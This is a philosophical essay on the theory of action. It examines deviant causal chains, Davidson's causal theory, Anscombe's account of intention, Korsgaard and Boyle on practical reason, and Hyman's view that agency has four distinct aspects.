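Sensitivity to intention is not enough, however. In the first section, wires moved a person's finger whenever an operator decided it should move. Suppose the operator instead reads the person's intentions and always produces exactly the movement she intends. The movement is now perfectly sensitive to her intention, but it depends on the operator's decision to cooperate, and it is doubtful that she moves her own finger.

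Brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a device, raise a related question without involving a second person. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, uses them to test the causal theory. He thinks the theory's viability depends on how it handles deviance. If a decoder reliably turns a paralysed woman's intention into cursor movement, it seems natural to say that she moves the cursor, even though the causal route is very unusual. So an unusual route cannot be what makes a causal chain deviant.

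Joshua Shepherd offers a more recent defence in *The Shape of Agency* (2021). He explains non-deviant causation partly by the agent's reliability, meaning that she must be able to come about as close to her plan repeatedly in similar circumstances. In *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd 2021), Kim Frost objects that this excludes clumsy successes. In Shepherd's own example, a nervous basketball player with his back to the basket wins the game with an awkward shot that he could hardly repeat. Shepherd denies that the player sank it intentionally. Frost thinks he may have, since he threw the ball towards the net because he knew where it was. She also imagines a man with late-stage Parkinson's disease who fires spasmodically into a dark room, hoping to hit his victim. If he succeeds, it is surely murder, however unreliable his aim. These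 examples suggest that we can recognise an action as intentional even when the agent has little control of Shepherd's kind.

Davidson explained these difficulties by arguing that a complete list of the conditions would give us a law that whenever they held, the person would act intentionally. He thought that there were no strict laws of this kind about beliefs and desires, so we could never spell out what "in the right way" stands for. But this leaves intact his original argument that reasons are causes. As Stout observes in *Deviant causal chains and causal processes*, a mental cause may be necessary for acting intentionally without being sufficient. The climber example shows only that a desire, a belief and a causal connection between them and the movement are not enough.

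Critics disagree about whether to keep the theory on these terms. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, would replace it with Harry Frankfurt's idea that a person acts when she guides her movements, whatever caused them. In Frankfurt's example, a driver lets his car coast downhill without touching the controls, because he is satisfied with its speed and direction. He is still guiding it, since he is ready to intervene. But what he is ready to correct depends on where he means to go, so the explanation still relies on intention. Paul, in *Deviant Formal Causation*, argues that the main rival to the causal theory, which comes from Anscombe, has its own deviance problem.

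### Desire as a disposition

Hyman and Stout think the remedies fail because they start from the wrong idea of causation. Following Hume, Davidson treats causation as a relation between two events that some law covers. Frost explains that if an account gives only a mental event, a bodily movement and a causal link between them, someone can always fill in the steps to make a deviant case. In *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013), Hyman argues that both sides in the dispute about reasons and causes relied on this mistaken idea of causation and also misunderstood dispositions.

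A glass is fragile if it is disposed to break when something strikes it. A shopkeeper may wrap it in newspaper because it is fragile, and the ink may leave a smudge. The smudge is an effect of the glass's fragility, but only breaking manifests it. Hyman thinks that a desire is also a disposition, and that an intentional action manifests it. If the climber lets go to be rid of the other man, his letting go manifests his desire. If the desire unnerves him and his hand slackens, the slackening is a side effect, like the smudge. On this view, the climber presents no special puzzle about the mind, since we must distinguish manifestations from side effects with glasses too.

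This account also helps with an old objection to Davidson. People usually know why they are acting without having observed any regularity in their behaviour, and some philosophers took this to show that reasons are not causes. According to *Reasons, Causes, Dispositions, and First-Person Authority*, Hyman replies that we can be immediately aware of causation without observing regularities.

But the account gives us no independent way to identify deviant chains. To find out whether the slackening manifested the climber's desire, we have to ask whether he let go in order to be rid of the other man, which is very nearly to ask whether he let go intentionally. This would defeat a reduction, but Hyman does not offer one. He says that the process by which a disposition manifests itself cannot be reduced to a sequence of events. Buckareff finds the approach promising but complains that Hyman leaves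 many of its details unspecified.

Hyman may reduce the psychological aspect to the physical one without meaning to. He lists power and cause as physical concepts. If a desire is a kind of causal power, and acting intentionally is manifesting it, he seems to have explained intention in physical terms.

The answer depends on how a desire differs from fragility. A desire has an aim, such as the climber's aim of being rid of the weight, and he can have the desire without ever acting on it. A glass does not break in order to be broken. Some philosophers nevertheless say that every disposition is directed at its manifestation, as a desire is directed at its satisfaction. If fragility and desire were directed in the same way, the concept of an aim would belong to the physical family, and the reduction would have made considerable progress. How a desire shows itself also depends on what the person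 believes. Someone who wants to leave a room heads for the door only if she thinks it is a way out, so we cannot state what triggers her desire without using another psychological concept.

In 1963 Davidson noticed a related difference between solubility and desire. The only test of solubility is whether something dissolves in water, but a desire shows itself in feelings and in many different actions. He denied that we could define a desire as a disposition to perform the actions it explains. Hyman can agree with this and still call a desire a disposition, just as we can call a whale a mammal without reducing whales to mammals in general. So Hyman's account does not define psychological concepts in physical terms. But it does not rule out that powers of the brain explain why people have the desires they do, which would be a reduction of the third grade.

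### Does the agent disappear?

The climber meets all of the causal theorist's conditions for action, yet he does not act. Perhaps this is because the conditions leave out the agent. Jennifer Hornsby argues in "Agency and Actions" (2004) that the standard story, in which beliefs and desires cause bodily movements, is not a story of agency. As Trakakis reports in *Agency and Action*, she thinks it describes a causal order in which agents have no place.

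Davidson had already answered an earlier version of this objection. Melden wrote that an agent whose conduct had causes would be "a helpless victim of all that occurs in and to him". Davidson replied that this assumes every cause needs somebody to do the causing. Some causes, including a person's own beliefs and desires, have no agent. The cashier is therefore not a victim of her wish to stay alive, though she may be a victim of the robber.

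He also argued that we gain nothing by adding the agent as a further cause. Suppose the cashier causes her hand to move, and her causing it is a separate event. If that event is an action, it needs explaining too. If it is not an action, it is more mysterious than what it was meant to explain. And if there is no separate event, "she caused it" only repeats that she was the agent. This is a good argument against using agent causation to explain agency, but it does not apply to Hyman's view that causation by agents and causation by events depend on each other and that neither is more basic.

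To show that the theory leaves out the agent, an objector needs a case in which a person's mental states do everything the theory requires and she still doesn't seem to take part. It isn't enough that the theory doesn't list the agent among the causes, since a chemist who explains water as hydrogen and oxygen doesn't list water among the ingredients. J. David Velleman gives such a case in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). A man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, but his replies grow sharper and they part in anger. Later he realises that weeks of small grievances had hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had made his remarks sharp. His desires led to an intention and the intention led to his words, without any attack of nerves, yet he may feel that his resentment was speaking and he was not.

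Velleman keeps the causal theory but asks what an agent contributes when she takes a full part in her action. His answer is that she weighs her motives and adds her own force to the one supported by better reasons. He thinks the desire to act in accordance with reasons can play this role. She can step back from any other desire and ask whether to act on it, but if she asks this about the desire to act in accordance with reasons, she is already looking for reasons, so that desire is still moving her. Velleman concludes that when this desire causes her to act, the agent herself is causing the action.

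Michael Bratman appeals instead to lasting commitments. In a 1996 essay, he says that a person identifies with a desire when she decides to treat it as giving her a reason and is satisfied with that decision, meaning that the decision does not conflict with her other decisions and policies. An addict who has decided not to treat her craving for a drug as a reason to take it does not identify with the craving. Bratman later gave the central role to general policies about what to count as a reason. He thinks such policies can represent where a person stands because they connect what she does now with her past and future, and so help to make these parts of a single life.

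Both philosophers explain self-government better than Davidson did, but it is not obvious that these states have the authority to stand in for the agent. A woman may come to feel that her long-standing policies are only habits left over from an earlier life, and that she acts for herself when she breaks one. Their question also differs from Hornsby's. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, from involuntary behaviour through the purposeful movements of a spider to intentional action, and treats "full-blooded" human agency as more demanding still. Velleman's angry man falls short of full-blooded agency, but he did insult his friend, and Hornsby wants to know what makes even that something he did.

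Velleman's answer also changes the causal theory's explanation of agency by adding a desire to act in accordance with reasons. Nobody could have this desire without some grasp of what a reason is, so the fullest kind of human action depends on the intellectual aspect of agency as well as the psychological one.

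## The view that practical reason unifies human agency

Velleman thinks that only the fullest kind of action requires a grasp of reasons. Other philosophers think that this grasp shapes all human action. They agree with Hyman that causing a change, wanting something, having a reason and choosing are different things, but they think that in human beings the capacity to act in the light of reasons makes each of them what it is. On this view, the cashier's ability to say why she is opening the till shapes both her wish to stay alive and the movement of her hand.

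### Anscombe's question

In 1956 Elizabeth Anscombe publicly opposed Oxford's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, whom she considered a murderer for the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* says she rejected the excuse that Truman merely signed a piece of paper. She also rejected the excuse that a bomber can make civilian deaths accidental by directing his intention, in his own mind, at something else. Rachael Wiseman argues that we cannot understand Anscombe's book on intention apart from these disputes.

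Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If we ask the cashier why she opened the till, she can say that the man would have shot her. If we ask a man why he is sawing Smith's plank, he may reject the question by saying that he didn't know it was Smith's, although he would have accepted it if we had asked why he was sawing a plank.

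The question also does not apply to involuntary movements, but Anscombe cannot simply say so, because the idea of the involuntary is part of what she wants to explain. She therefore begins with what people know about their own movements without observing them. Someone falling asleep knows that her leg jerked, but she could learn the cause only by investigating. The cashier who flinches knows straight away that the bang made her jump. Anscombe calls this "mental causality" and distinguishes it from having a reason. Davidson's climber is another example. If asked why he let go, he would have to say that the thought of letting go unnerved him, which explains what caused the movement without giving a purpose for it.

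This classifies the climber's case correctly without specifying the right sort of causal chain, but it does not reduce intention to something simpler. Anscombe warns that explaining "action" by "reason for acting" and then "reason for acting" by "action" may be circular. She also admits that the distinction between causes and reasons is sometimes unclear, as when someone says "I put it down because he told me to".

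### The man at the pump

Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, the people in the house lead a murderous regime, and the man knows all this. He is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. At the same time he is contracting muscles, making the pump click and casting a shadow on some rocks.

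Repeating the question shows which of these things he is doing intentionally. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he is replenishing the water supply. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each answer is often a further description of the same action. The muscles and the shadow do not appear in these answers. Anscombe concludes that he is performing one action with several descriptions, ordered as means to ends, and that the last description gives the intention with which he does everything before it.

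Someone planning the murder would go through the same series backwards, from the death of the inhabitants to the movement of an arm. Anscombe, following Aristotle, calls this practical reasoning, but she does not think the man need have gone through it in his head. Setting out this reasoning in full would usually be absurd. The reasoning describes an order in what he does, whatever he was thinking at the time. So she denies that we attribute an extra feature to an action, present when he performs it, by calling it intentional. She also denies that an inner act of intending determines what he is really doing.

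Suppose the man knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." If this is true, he is not poisoning anyone intentionally, because the poisoning is not part of his reason for pumping. But Anscombe doubts that people can settle what they intend just by what they say about it. A man who had no job to do and came to the pump only after hearing about the poison could hardly give this answer truthfully.

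This makes the psychological aspect of agency depend heavily on the intellectual one, but the intellectual aspect also depends on the psychological. Anscombe says that practical reasoning starts from something wanted, and without a want there would be nothing for the man's successive answers to lead to. Anyone hoping to use her book to reduce intention to reasons would first have to explain wanting.

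### Knowing what one is doing

The pumping man can say, without looking, that he is pumping. Anscombe calls this practical knowledge, which is the knowledge an agent has, without relying on observation, of what she is intentionally doing. The idea is easy to accept when an agent waves her arm with her eyes closed, but much harder when she paints a wall yellow, since the paint might be the wrong colour or the brush might be dry. One might say that the painter knows only her intention in this way and has to look to find out about the wall.

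Anscombe refuses to divide an agent's knowledge of what she is doing into knowledge of something inside her and knowledge of what happens. Opening a window just is making certain movements with a certain result, so someone who knows that she is opening it must know that she is making those movements with that result. If what we really do is something inside us, and the rest merely follows, we have gone back to explaining action by volitions, or inner acts of will.

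She explains what is special about this knowledge by comparing two lists. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has margarine in his basket and the detective has written "butter", the detective's record is wrong. If the shopping list says "butter", the mistake is in the shopping, and nobody would correct it by crossing out "butter" on the list. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is like the shopping list, because what she does is supposed to match it.

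Later Anscombe imagines a man who directs the construction of a building only by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving any reports. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, thinks Anscombe is defining practical knowledge by example here. The director needs a superhuman imagination because he has to settle every question in the right order, and on Özaltun's reading he is the builder because he settles what to do next. He never touches a brick, but the workmen who do also cause changes, so they are agents in Hyman's physical sense, whether or not they settle anything about the building.

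Anscombe borrows from Thomas Aquinas the phrase that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* warns against reading this in light of the causal theory, which she rejected. On the usual interpretation, practical knowledge is a formal cause in Aristotle's sense. It makes the action the kind of thing it is, as a plan gives a house its structure. In *The Efficacy of the Good*, O'Connell (2018) objects that this does not explain how the action comes about at all, just as a plan alone does not build a house. Aristotle used a second notion, the efficient cause, to explain how changes come about. O'Connell proposes that practical reason is itself a causal power of a special, rational kind. He may be right, but power and cause are physical concepts, so his proposal adds the physical aspect to the intellectual one rather than reducing the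 physical to it.

### Korsgaard on making oneself an agent

Christine Korsgaard draws on Kant to argue that agency is unified. *Self-Constitution* (2009) starts from people's awareness of their own impulses. A frightened deer runs, but a frightened person notices that she wants to run and has to decide whether her fear is a reason to do so. Korsgaard thinks that an action must come from the person as a whole and not merely from some force within her. Before the person decides, there are only competing impulses. By deciding on a principle, she unifies herself into someone who can act, which is what Korsgaard means by saying that acting is constituting oneself.

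Korsgaard argues that only some principles can unify a person. Suppose someone resolves to follow a desire just this once, without taking her decision to bear on other occasions. According to Korsgaard, nothing then distinguishes her from the desire. A moment later she will be identical with some other desire, and no one person will have had both. To be more than a series of impulses, she must treat her reason as one that would hold again in similar circumstances. Korsgaard takes this requirement to be the source of Kant's categorical imperative, the demand to act only on principles that one could will as universal laws. Kant's other principle, that whoever wills an end must also will the means, enables the person to have effects in the world.

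These principles are constitutive of action, roughly as giving shelter is constitutive of a house. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but a building that gives no shelter at all is not a house. Similarly, Korsgaard thinks people can act badly by following the principles of reason imperfectly, but someone who abandoned them altogether would not be acting.

This is the most ambitious theory in the group, because it uses principles of reason to explain what an agent is and what it is to choose. Kieran Setiya thinks it promises too much. Lillehammer explains in *Practical Knowledge*, a review of Setiya's essays, that Setiya accepts that the nature of agency supports some basic norms but thinks it is too "thin" to support ethical ones. To succeed at acting as such, agents need only do what they set out to do, and a competent robber meets that standard.

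If Setiya is right, Korsgaard cannot derive morality from agency. She could still be right about the ethical aspect in Hyman's sense, which the robber's actions have as fully as anyone's. Her own account of animals is a bigger problem for a reduction. She thinks that animals act too, and that instincts do for them what principles do for us. So rational principles explain how human beings manage to be agents, but not what it is to be an agent, which must be something we have in common with the deer.

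### Adding reason or changing the animal

Korsgaard's deer acts on its impulses, and a person seems to have the same impulses plus the capacity to reflect on them. Matthew Boyle thinks this very common way of describing people is a mistake. In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Boyle (2012) calls a theory additive if it explains perceiving and desiring without mentioning reasons, then adds a separate capacity to monitor and regulate them. Velleman's theory looks additive because it starts with ordinary motives and adds a desire to act in accordance with reasons. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward finds the same tendency in work on embodied cognition that treats reasoning as a distinct layer on top of skilled bodily engagement with the world.

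Boyle has two objections, both modeled on classic problems for Descartes's dualism of mind and body. The first is the Interaction Problem. If desire and reason are independent capacities, the additive theorist has to explain how reason guides desire in the right way, rather than merely exerting force on it. Causal theorists had a similar difficulty with the climber.

The second is the Unity Problem. If I am the one who reflects, and the desires belong to an animal whose life I supervise, why do I call that animal "I" and not "it"? This use of "I" may prove less than Boyle wants. The cashier also says "I" when she reports that she is digesting her lunch, and nobody concludes from this that reason has transformed her digestion. A transformative theorist has to explain why desire is different. The best answer seems to be that people are answerable for what they want in a way that they are not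 answerable for their digestion.

An example of Anscombe's suggests this answer. If someone says he wants a saucer of mud, we can ask him what for, and if he insists that he wants it for nothing at all, we don't know what to make of him. Anscombe thinks we can keep asking until he mentions something desirable about having the mud. It would be silly to ask a pig the same question. Setiya denies that people must see anything good in what they do, and Davidson's example of a man who longs to drink a can of paint supports him. But even this man, unlike a pig, can wonder whether what he wants is worth having.

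Boyle himself holds that reason is transformative: it changes all our principal mental powers, rather than being one more power alongside them, so that our minds differ in kind from those of other animals. He traces this idea to Aristotle in *Essentially Rational Animals* (2012). *Intellectual Animal* notes that he argues powerfully that we need such an account but does not provide it in full.

In *Life and Action* (2008), Michael Thompson begins with explanations such as "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette", which explain one thing a person is doing by a larger thing she is also doing, without mentioning a desire or belief. The pumping man's action has the same structure. Thompson thinks a movement is an intentional action because it has this kind of rational order, not because of something in the mind that comes before it. Sebastian Rödl goes further. According to O'Connell,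 he and Eric Marcus identify intentional actions with the kind of judgment that concludes a piece of practical reasoning.

### The argument against separability

We can put the case that these philosophers make against treating the four aspects separately as follows.

1. Human beings can act in the light of reasons.
2. This capacity is not an addition to animal desire, movement and choice, but changes what each of them is in a human being.
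3. So we cannot say what it is for a human being to want something, move her hand or choose without mentioning reasons.
4. If we cannot say what falls under one family of concepts without mentioning another family, then the first is not separate from the second.
5. So the physical, psychological and ethical aspects of human agency are not separate from the intellectual aspect.

If "separate" means "irreducible", Hyman must deny the fourth premise, and he has good grounds to. We cannot say what a debtor is without mentioning a creditor, but debtors do not reduce to creditors. Anscombe mentions wanting in her account of reasons, just as she mentions reasons in her account of intention. If mentioning were enough for reduction, each would reduce to the other, but two things cannot each reduce to the other.

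If "separate" means "fully explicable on its own", the fourth premise is true by definition, and the conclusion is compatible with the distinctness view. The conclusion would still matter because it would mean, for example, that nobody could complete a theory of human movement before starting a theory of reasons. Anyone who wants to argue that each aspect can be fully explained on its own has to reject the second premise.

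One objection to the view that reason transforms our other capacities relies on a comparison with other animals. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a talk abstract from Washington University in St. Louis, argues that if other animals do not perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, they do not perceive at all. The same argument would apply to desire. Either a cat wants a fish in the sense in which we want it, and reason has not changed what wanting is, or the cat doesn't want it.

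Boyle can answer that human and animal desire are two species of one genus, just as owls and submarines both really move, though in very different ways. This reply to the dilemma seems right to me, but it requires Boyle to concede that there is a general concept of desire which covers the cat and which we can grasp without the concept of a reason. Hyman's physical concepts are even more general, since they also apply to the wind.

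A reduction would need the stronger premise that reason wholly explains the other aspects. Rödl and Marcus come closest to this when they identify actions with judgments. O'Connell objects that actions take time in a way that judgments do not. A girl can be walking to school without having walked there yet, and she may never arrive. He argues that nothing about a judgment corresponds to this. The unfinished walk is a change in progress, so the identification fails to capture the physical aspect of agency.

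Voluntariness is also hard to explain in terms of practical reason. The frightened cashier and the robber's accomplice act for different reasons, but both have the capacity to act for reasons. If the courts are right that only the accomplice acts voluntarily, this capacity cannot explain the difference. Anscombe herself allowed that people do some things voluntarily but not intentionally.

### The writer and his carbon copies

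Davidson's best-known objection to Anscombe concerns a man writing on a pile of paper with carbon sheets in between. He presses hard, intending to make ten legible copies, but he neither knows nor is confident that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, Davidson says, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is. As Özaltun recounts, this objection was so influential that for a while most philosophers gave up trying to understand intentional action through the agent's knowledge.

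The shopping list does not help here, because it shows where the mistake lies when someone fails, and Davidson's man is succeeding. He does not know that he is succeeding because he does not believe it.

Some philosophers claim only that the agent knows what he intends or is trying to do. He does know this, but Anscombe would think the claim concedes too much, because she wanted the agent's knowledge to extend to what actually happens. John McDowell, whom Özaltun quotes, likewise insists that what agents say they are doing must be true "in the ordinary way".

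Setiya's weaker condition fits the case better. As Lillehammer summarizes it, a person who does something intentionally either has some confidence that he is doing it or does it by doing other things that he has some confidence he is doing. The writer makes the copies by pressing on the paper, and he has no doubt that he is pressing. Lillehammer likes this proposal because people are often unclear about what they are doing, so a stricter condition would apply to very little of it. But confidence is not knowledge, and it would be odd to say that the writer's modest hopes for the tenth sheet give his action its form.

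Thompson offers a different solution. He holds that practical knowledge concerns only what is still under way, because once an action is complete there is nothing left to do. Perhaps the writer can know that he is making ten copies even if his first attempt does not reach the last sheet, provided he will check the pile and go over the faint ones again. But this does not work if he has only one chance and the copies go straight into a sealed envelope. A defender must then say that the writer only hopes to make ten copies, or that he gets lucky, and neither sounds right if he is strong and presses as hard as he can.

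I think Davidson's example refutes the claim that we always know what we are intentionally doing. It does much less to undermine the idea that intentional action is action to which the question "Why?" applies. If we tell the writer that all ten sheets are legible and ask him why he made so many, he will answer that there are ten people on the committee, not that he had no idea he was making them.

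### Infants

If human desire and movement depend on the capacity to act for reasons, the behavior of infants is hard to explain. An eight-month-old baby reaching for a rattle wants it, moves her arm to get it, and objects if someone takes it away, but she cannot say why she wants it or ask herself whether she should.

A transformative theorist may say that an infant who wants a rattle has animal desires now and will have rational ones later. This would mean that a human being can want things before she has reasons. The theorist would also need to explain how one kind of desire turns into the other, since the infant's wish for the rattle doesn't seem to change so dramatically.

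The more promising reply is that rationality belongs to the kind of creature the baby is. A newborn kitten cannot see, but it belongs to a kind of animal that sees, and we would misunderstand its closed eyes if we forgot this. Similarly, the baby's reaching is an early stage of something that will include giving reasons. This explains why we talk to babies and ask them what they want long before they can answer. Even so, we can correctly describe her as wanting and reaching today without knowing how she will develop. She would still be reaching for the rattle if she had a condition that prevented her from ever learning to reason.

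### Acts without a reason

Adults also do things for no reason. Someone doodles during a meeting and, when asked why, says "No particular reason." Anscombe thinks this answer accepts the question, just as "None" accepts the question of how much money I have in my pocket. She adds that the question "Why?" would not exist, and neither would intentional action, if this were the only answer anyone ever gave. On this view, doodling is intentional because it occurs in the life of someone who mostly has reasons. This is a good reply, although it makes the doodle intentional because of what the doodler does at other times.

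Rosalind Hursthouse describes harder cases in "Arational Actions" (1991). In one, a woman overcome by hatred gouges out the eyes in a photograph of her enemy. She does it intentionally, but she doesn't believe that it will hurt anyone or achieve anything. Asked why, she can say "Because I hate her", which Anscombe could count as a motive that interprets the act without giving it a further aim. So the question "Why?" still applies. But her answer looks more like a description of her state of mind than a consideration in favour of gouging the photograph, and causal theorists find this kind of case the easiest to explain.

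In other cases the question does not apply. Brian O'Shaughnessy pointed out that people move their tongues without noticing. If someone draws our attention to this, we say that we didn't know we were doing it. Hyman's sleeper, who pulls up a blanket, could say the same in the morning. These movements are not spasms, and nobody else produces them. Aquinas would class them with a man's stroking his beard while thinking about something else, which he calls an act of a human being but not a human act, because it does not come from deliberate reason. The distinction is sensible, and it allows defenders of the reason-based view to hold that reason unifies all human acts. But the man is still moving his hand, and the distinction does not explain what makes that movement his.

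## The view that the four aspects are distinct

A man who strokes his beard while thinking about something else moves his hand, but his reasons do not explain what makes the movement his. Hyman would expect an explanation in terms of reasons to fail here. He thinks the traditional idea of a will merged the four aspects of agency, which led philosophers to confuse very different problems or to assume that one solution would work for all of them.

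The publisher's description of Hyman's book lists some of these problems. One is how the movements we cause personally, such as those of our legs when we walk, differ from those we do not, such as the contraction of the heart. Another is whether someone who acts under duress acts voluntarily. A believer in the will addresses both problems by looking for an act of will. The heart contracts without one, so we do not contract our hearts. In the case of duress, the English judge whom Jotwell quotes says that threats may have "over-borne" the will of the accused. But the cashier does exercise her will when she hands over the money, since she has seen the danger and decided what to do about it. Her excuse therefore cannot be that an act of will is missing, as it is when the heart contracts.

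Hyman thinks that these confusions outlived the belief in volitions. According to the abstract of his book, twentieth-century philosophers attacked the idea that willing causes our acts, but still tended to equate the aspects of agency or reduce one to another. For example, believers in volitions overlooked voluntary passivity, such as letting oneself fall asleep. Gilbert Ryle, Peter Geach and Alan White all rejected volitions, yet Hyman complains that they too ignored voluntary passivity or denied that it exists.

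Philosophers of action still have trouble keeping their questions separate. Their central question is usually "What makes something an action?", but according to the entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this question changes depending on what we contrast action with. Someone may be asking how intentional action differs from mere activity, or how raising an arm differs from the arm's going up, and an answer to one of these questions need not answer the other.

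Hyman regards his list of aspects as incomplete and their names as optional. He also does not think the aspects operate separately in anyone's life. A nurse who gives an injection moves her hand, means to relieve the patient's pain, knows the dose and could have refused, but she performs only one act. According to Buckareff, Hyman holds that we have to consider the aspects separately and also understand how they are related.

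### Philosophers who had separated some of them

Aristotle discusses voluntariness in the *Nicomachean Ethics* without any theory of volitions. He holds that ignorance can make an act not voluntary, and he divides unknowing acts into those the person regrets and those she does not. Hyman traces the modern distinction between "involuntary" and "not voluntary" to this passage, although philosophers no longer draw it in terms of regret. Aristotle also says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, because choice in his sense requires deliberation. He therefore separates voluntariness from choice, whereas Hyman puts the two concepts in the same family.

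Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished actions from events. "An act is not a change in the world", he wrote in *Norm and Action* (1963), but it may be the bringing about of one. For example, Caesar's death is a change, and Brutus's killing him is the causing of that change. If an action is not one of the events that lead from the brain to the moving arm, there is no reason to look for it at the start of that series, where the will-based view places the volition.

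Anthony Kenny, in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), separated agency from the mind by arguing that wherever there are natural substances there are natural agents with natural powers. Hyman thinks that even this is too narrow, because a synthetic detergent cleans as actively as soap. Maria Alvarez, who wrote "Agents and their Actions" (1998) with Hyman, later challenged Davidson's argument that the logic of sentences about actions commits us to actions as events. On her analysis, these sentences refer to the changes that agents cause, not to the actions themselves. "Brutus killed Caesar" would commit us to Caesar's death but not to a second event of killing.

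### The argument from mismatches

Hyman's claim is more general than any of these. We can test it by taking one concept from each family: causing a change, having a reason, intending and voluntariness. These form six pairs, and for each pair we can ask whether each concept ever applies without the other.

If one concept applies in cases where another does not, the two concepts differ, but one may still be a special case of the other. For example, every murder is a killing but not every killing is a murder, so we can define murder as a certain kind of killing. That definition would fail if some murders were not killings. Neither concept is a special case of the other if each applies in some cases where the other does not.

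The table combines cases from Hyman and his opponents with a few ordinary ones.

| Pair | First without second | Second without first | Clear in both directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a change, intending | A sleeper pulls up a blanket | Someone intends to learn Greek but has not begun | Yes |
| Causing a change, having a reason | The wind bends a branch | Someone believes that it has rained because the street is wet | Yes |
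| Causing a change, voluntariness | A walker treads on an ant without noticing | Someone remains in exile by choice | Yes |
| Intending, having a reason | Someone doodles for no particular reason | The belief about the rain | No, the doodle is disputed |
| Intending, voluntariness | The cashier hands over the money | A runner wears out her shoes, as she knows, without meaning to | No, the cashier is disputed |
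| Having a reason, voluntariness | The belief about the rain, which she cannot help | The runner, who has no reason for wearing out her shoes | Yes, but the first case is not an action |

Of the four aspects, the physical is the most clearly distinct from the others. Davidson would object that neither the wind nor the sleeper is an agent. Hyman answers that "build" means the same whether Paul builds a shed or wasps build a nest, which it could not if action necessarily involved thought. The word does not imply that the builder knows what he is doing, even though we assume that Paul did when we hear that he built a shed. We also assume that the Pope was wearing clothes when we hear that he walked across St Peter's Square, but being dressed is not part of what "walk" means.

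Like Hyman, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem able to exhibit genuine agency. Davidson could reserve the word "agent" for beings with intentions. The wind would still cause changes without intending them, but he could say that this mismatch has no bearing on human agency. The sleeper is therefore a more useful example than the wind, though also a more controversial one.

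The cashier is the most important disputed case. Some jurists say that she chooses to hand over the money and so does it voluntarily. Suppose they are right, and that people do voluntarily whatever they do intentionally. The two concepts would still differ, because the runner wears out her shoes voluntarily but not intentionally. But we could cover her case with a broader definition: a person does something voluntarily if she intends it, or if she knowingly brings it about by doing something she intends. This definition uses psychological, intellectual and physical concepts but no ethical ones. The cashier is a counterexample to it if the courts are right that she does not hand over the money voluntarily, so whether the ethical aspect is distinct depends heavily on what we say about duress.

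Intending and having a reason are also hard to separate if we consider only actions. Nobody has produced a clear case of acting for a reason without acting intentionally. The doodler seems to act intentionally without a reason, but Davidson would say that the doodler's desire to doodle, together with his belief that he is doodling, is his reason. If Davidson is right, acting intentionally and acting for a reason may coincide exactly. Only cases outside action, such as the belief about the rain, would then separate the two concepts. Even an exact match would not show which concept explained the other.

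Another limitation of the argument is that mismatches can show that two concepts are different, but not that the concepts fall into four groups. Mismatches as clear as any in the table also occur between concepts in the same family. For example, people believe things they do not know, and want things they have no intention of getting.

### What makes a family of concepts?

Hornsby suggested a fifth, "metaphysical" aspect, which raises this question too. Hyman replied that her comments were about the concepts he had discussed as physical. On his view, a family is defined by the concepts in it, whatever sort of thing they apply to.

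Hyman's older argument against Hornsby supports this reply. Hornsby held that when Paul turns his head, his turning it is an event that causes the head to move. Hyman argues that this leads to an infinite regress. "Rock" has the same meaning in "Mary rocked the cradle" and "The explosion rocked the building". If Mary's rocking of the cradle is an event that causes the cradle to move, then the explosion's rocking of the building should also be an event, distinct from the explosion, that causes the building to move. But then this event also rocks the building, and its rocking of the building is yet another event, and so on. Hyman concludes that the causing of a change is never one of the causes of that change.

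Hornsby avoids the regress by limiting her claim to persisting things such as people, which excludes explosions. Hyman says the regress gives her a motive for this restriction but does not justify it. He has a point, since the verb "rock" means the same thing whether its subject is a person or an explosion.

This dispute is metaphysical, because it is about what kind of thing an action is, but it involves only agents, causes, events and changes. We can also ask metaphysical questions about the other families, such as whether a desire is a disposition or whether a reason is a fact. So "metaphysical" describes a kind of question we can ask about any aspect of agency, and Hyman is right not to count it as a fifth aspect.

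Hyman's reply does not explain why cause and power belong to one family of concepts and intention to another. Perhaps the concepts in a family explain one another, as when he defines action by relating it to agents, powers, causes and events, or explains voluntariness roughly in terms of choice and compulsion. But some of his other definitions relate concepts from different families, which counts against this answer.

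### Definitions that cross the families

According to Hyman, people who act out of ignorance do not act voluntarily, and ignorance falls under the same aspect of agency as knowledge. He takes knowledge to be an ability to be guided by facts, and abilities are powers. A desire is a disposition that manifests in action, and he understands dispositions as causal powers too. As Buckareff reads him, an intention is just the content of the desire because of which someone acts.

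Reducing intention to desire would not trouble Hyman, because both concepts are psychological. The other definitions look more awkward for him. He explains voluntariness partly in terms of ignorance, which is an intellectual concept, and he explains both knowledge and desire partly in terms of powers, which are physical. He does not explain power in terms of desire, knowledge or voluntariness. A critic could say that he has made a good start on reducing the other three aspects to the physical one.

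Hyman can reply that none of these definitions explains a concept *wholly* in terms of concepts from another family. The ability to digest milk is an ability too, so calling knowledge an ability explains little about it. Knowledge is distinctive because it enables us to be guided by facts. This presumably means that we can treat facts as reasons for what we think or do, and "reason" is an intellectual concept. Similarly, a desire differs from most other dispositions in having an aim.

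An act done out of ignorance or under compulsion is not voluntary, and Hyman allows that compulsion may be physical, psychological, moral or of some other kind. A shove and a threat have little in common physically or psychologically, but both can leave someone without a choice, and choice is an ethical concept.

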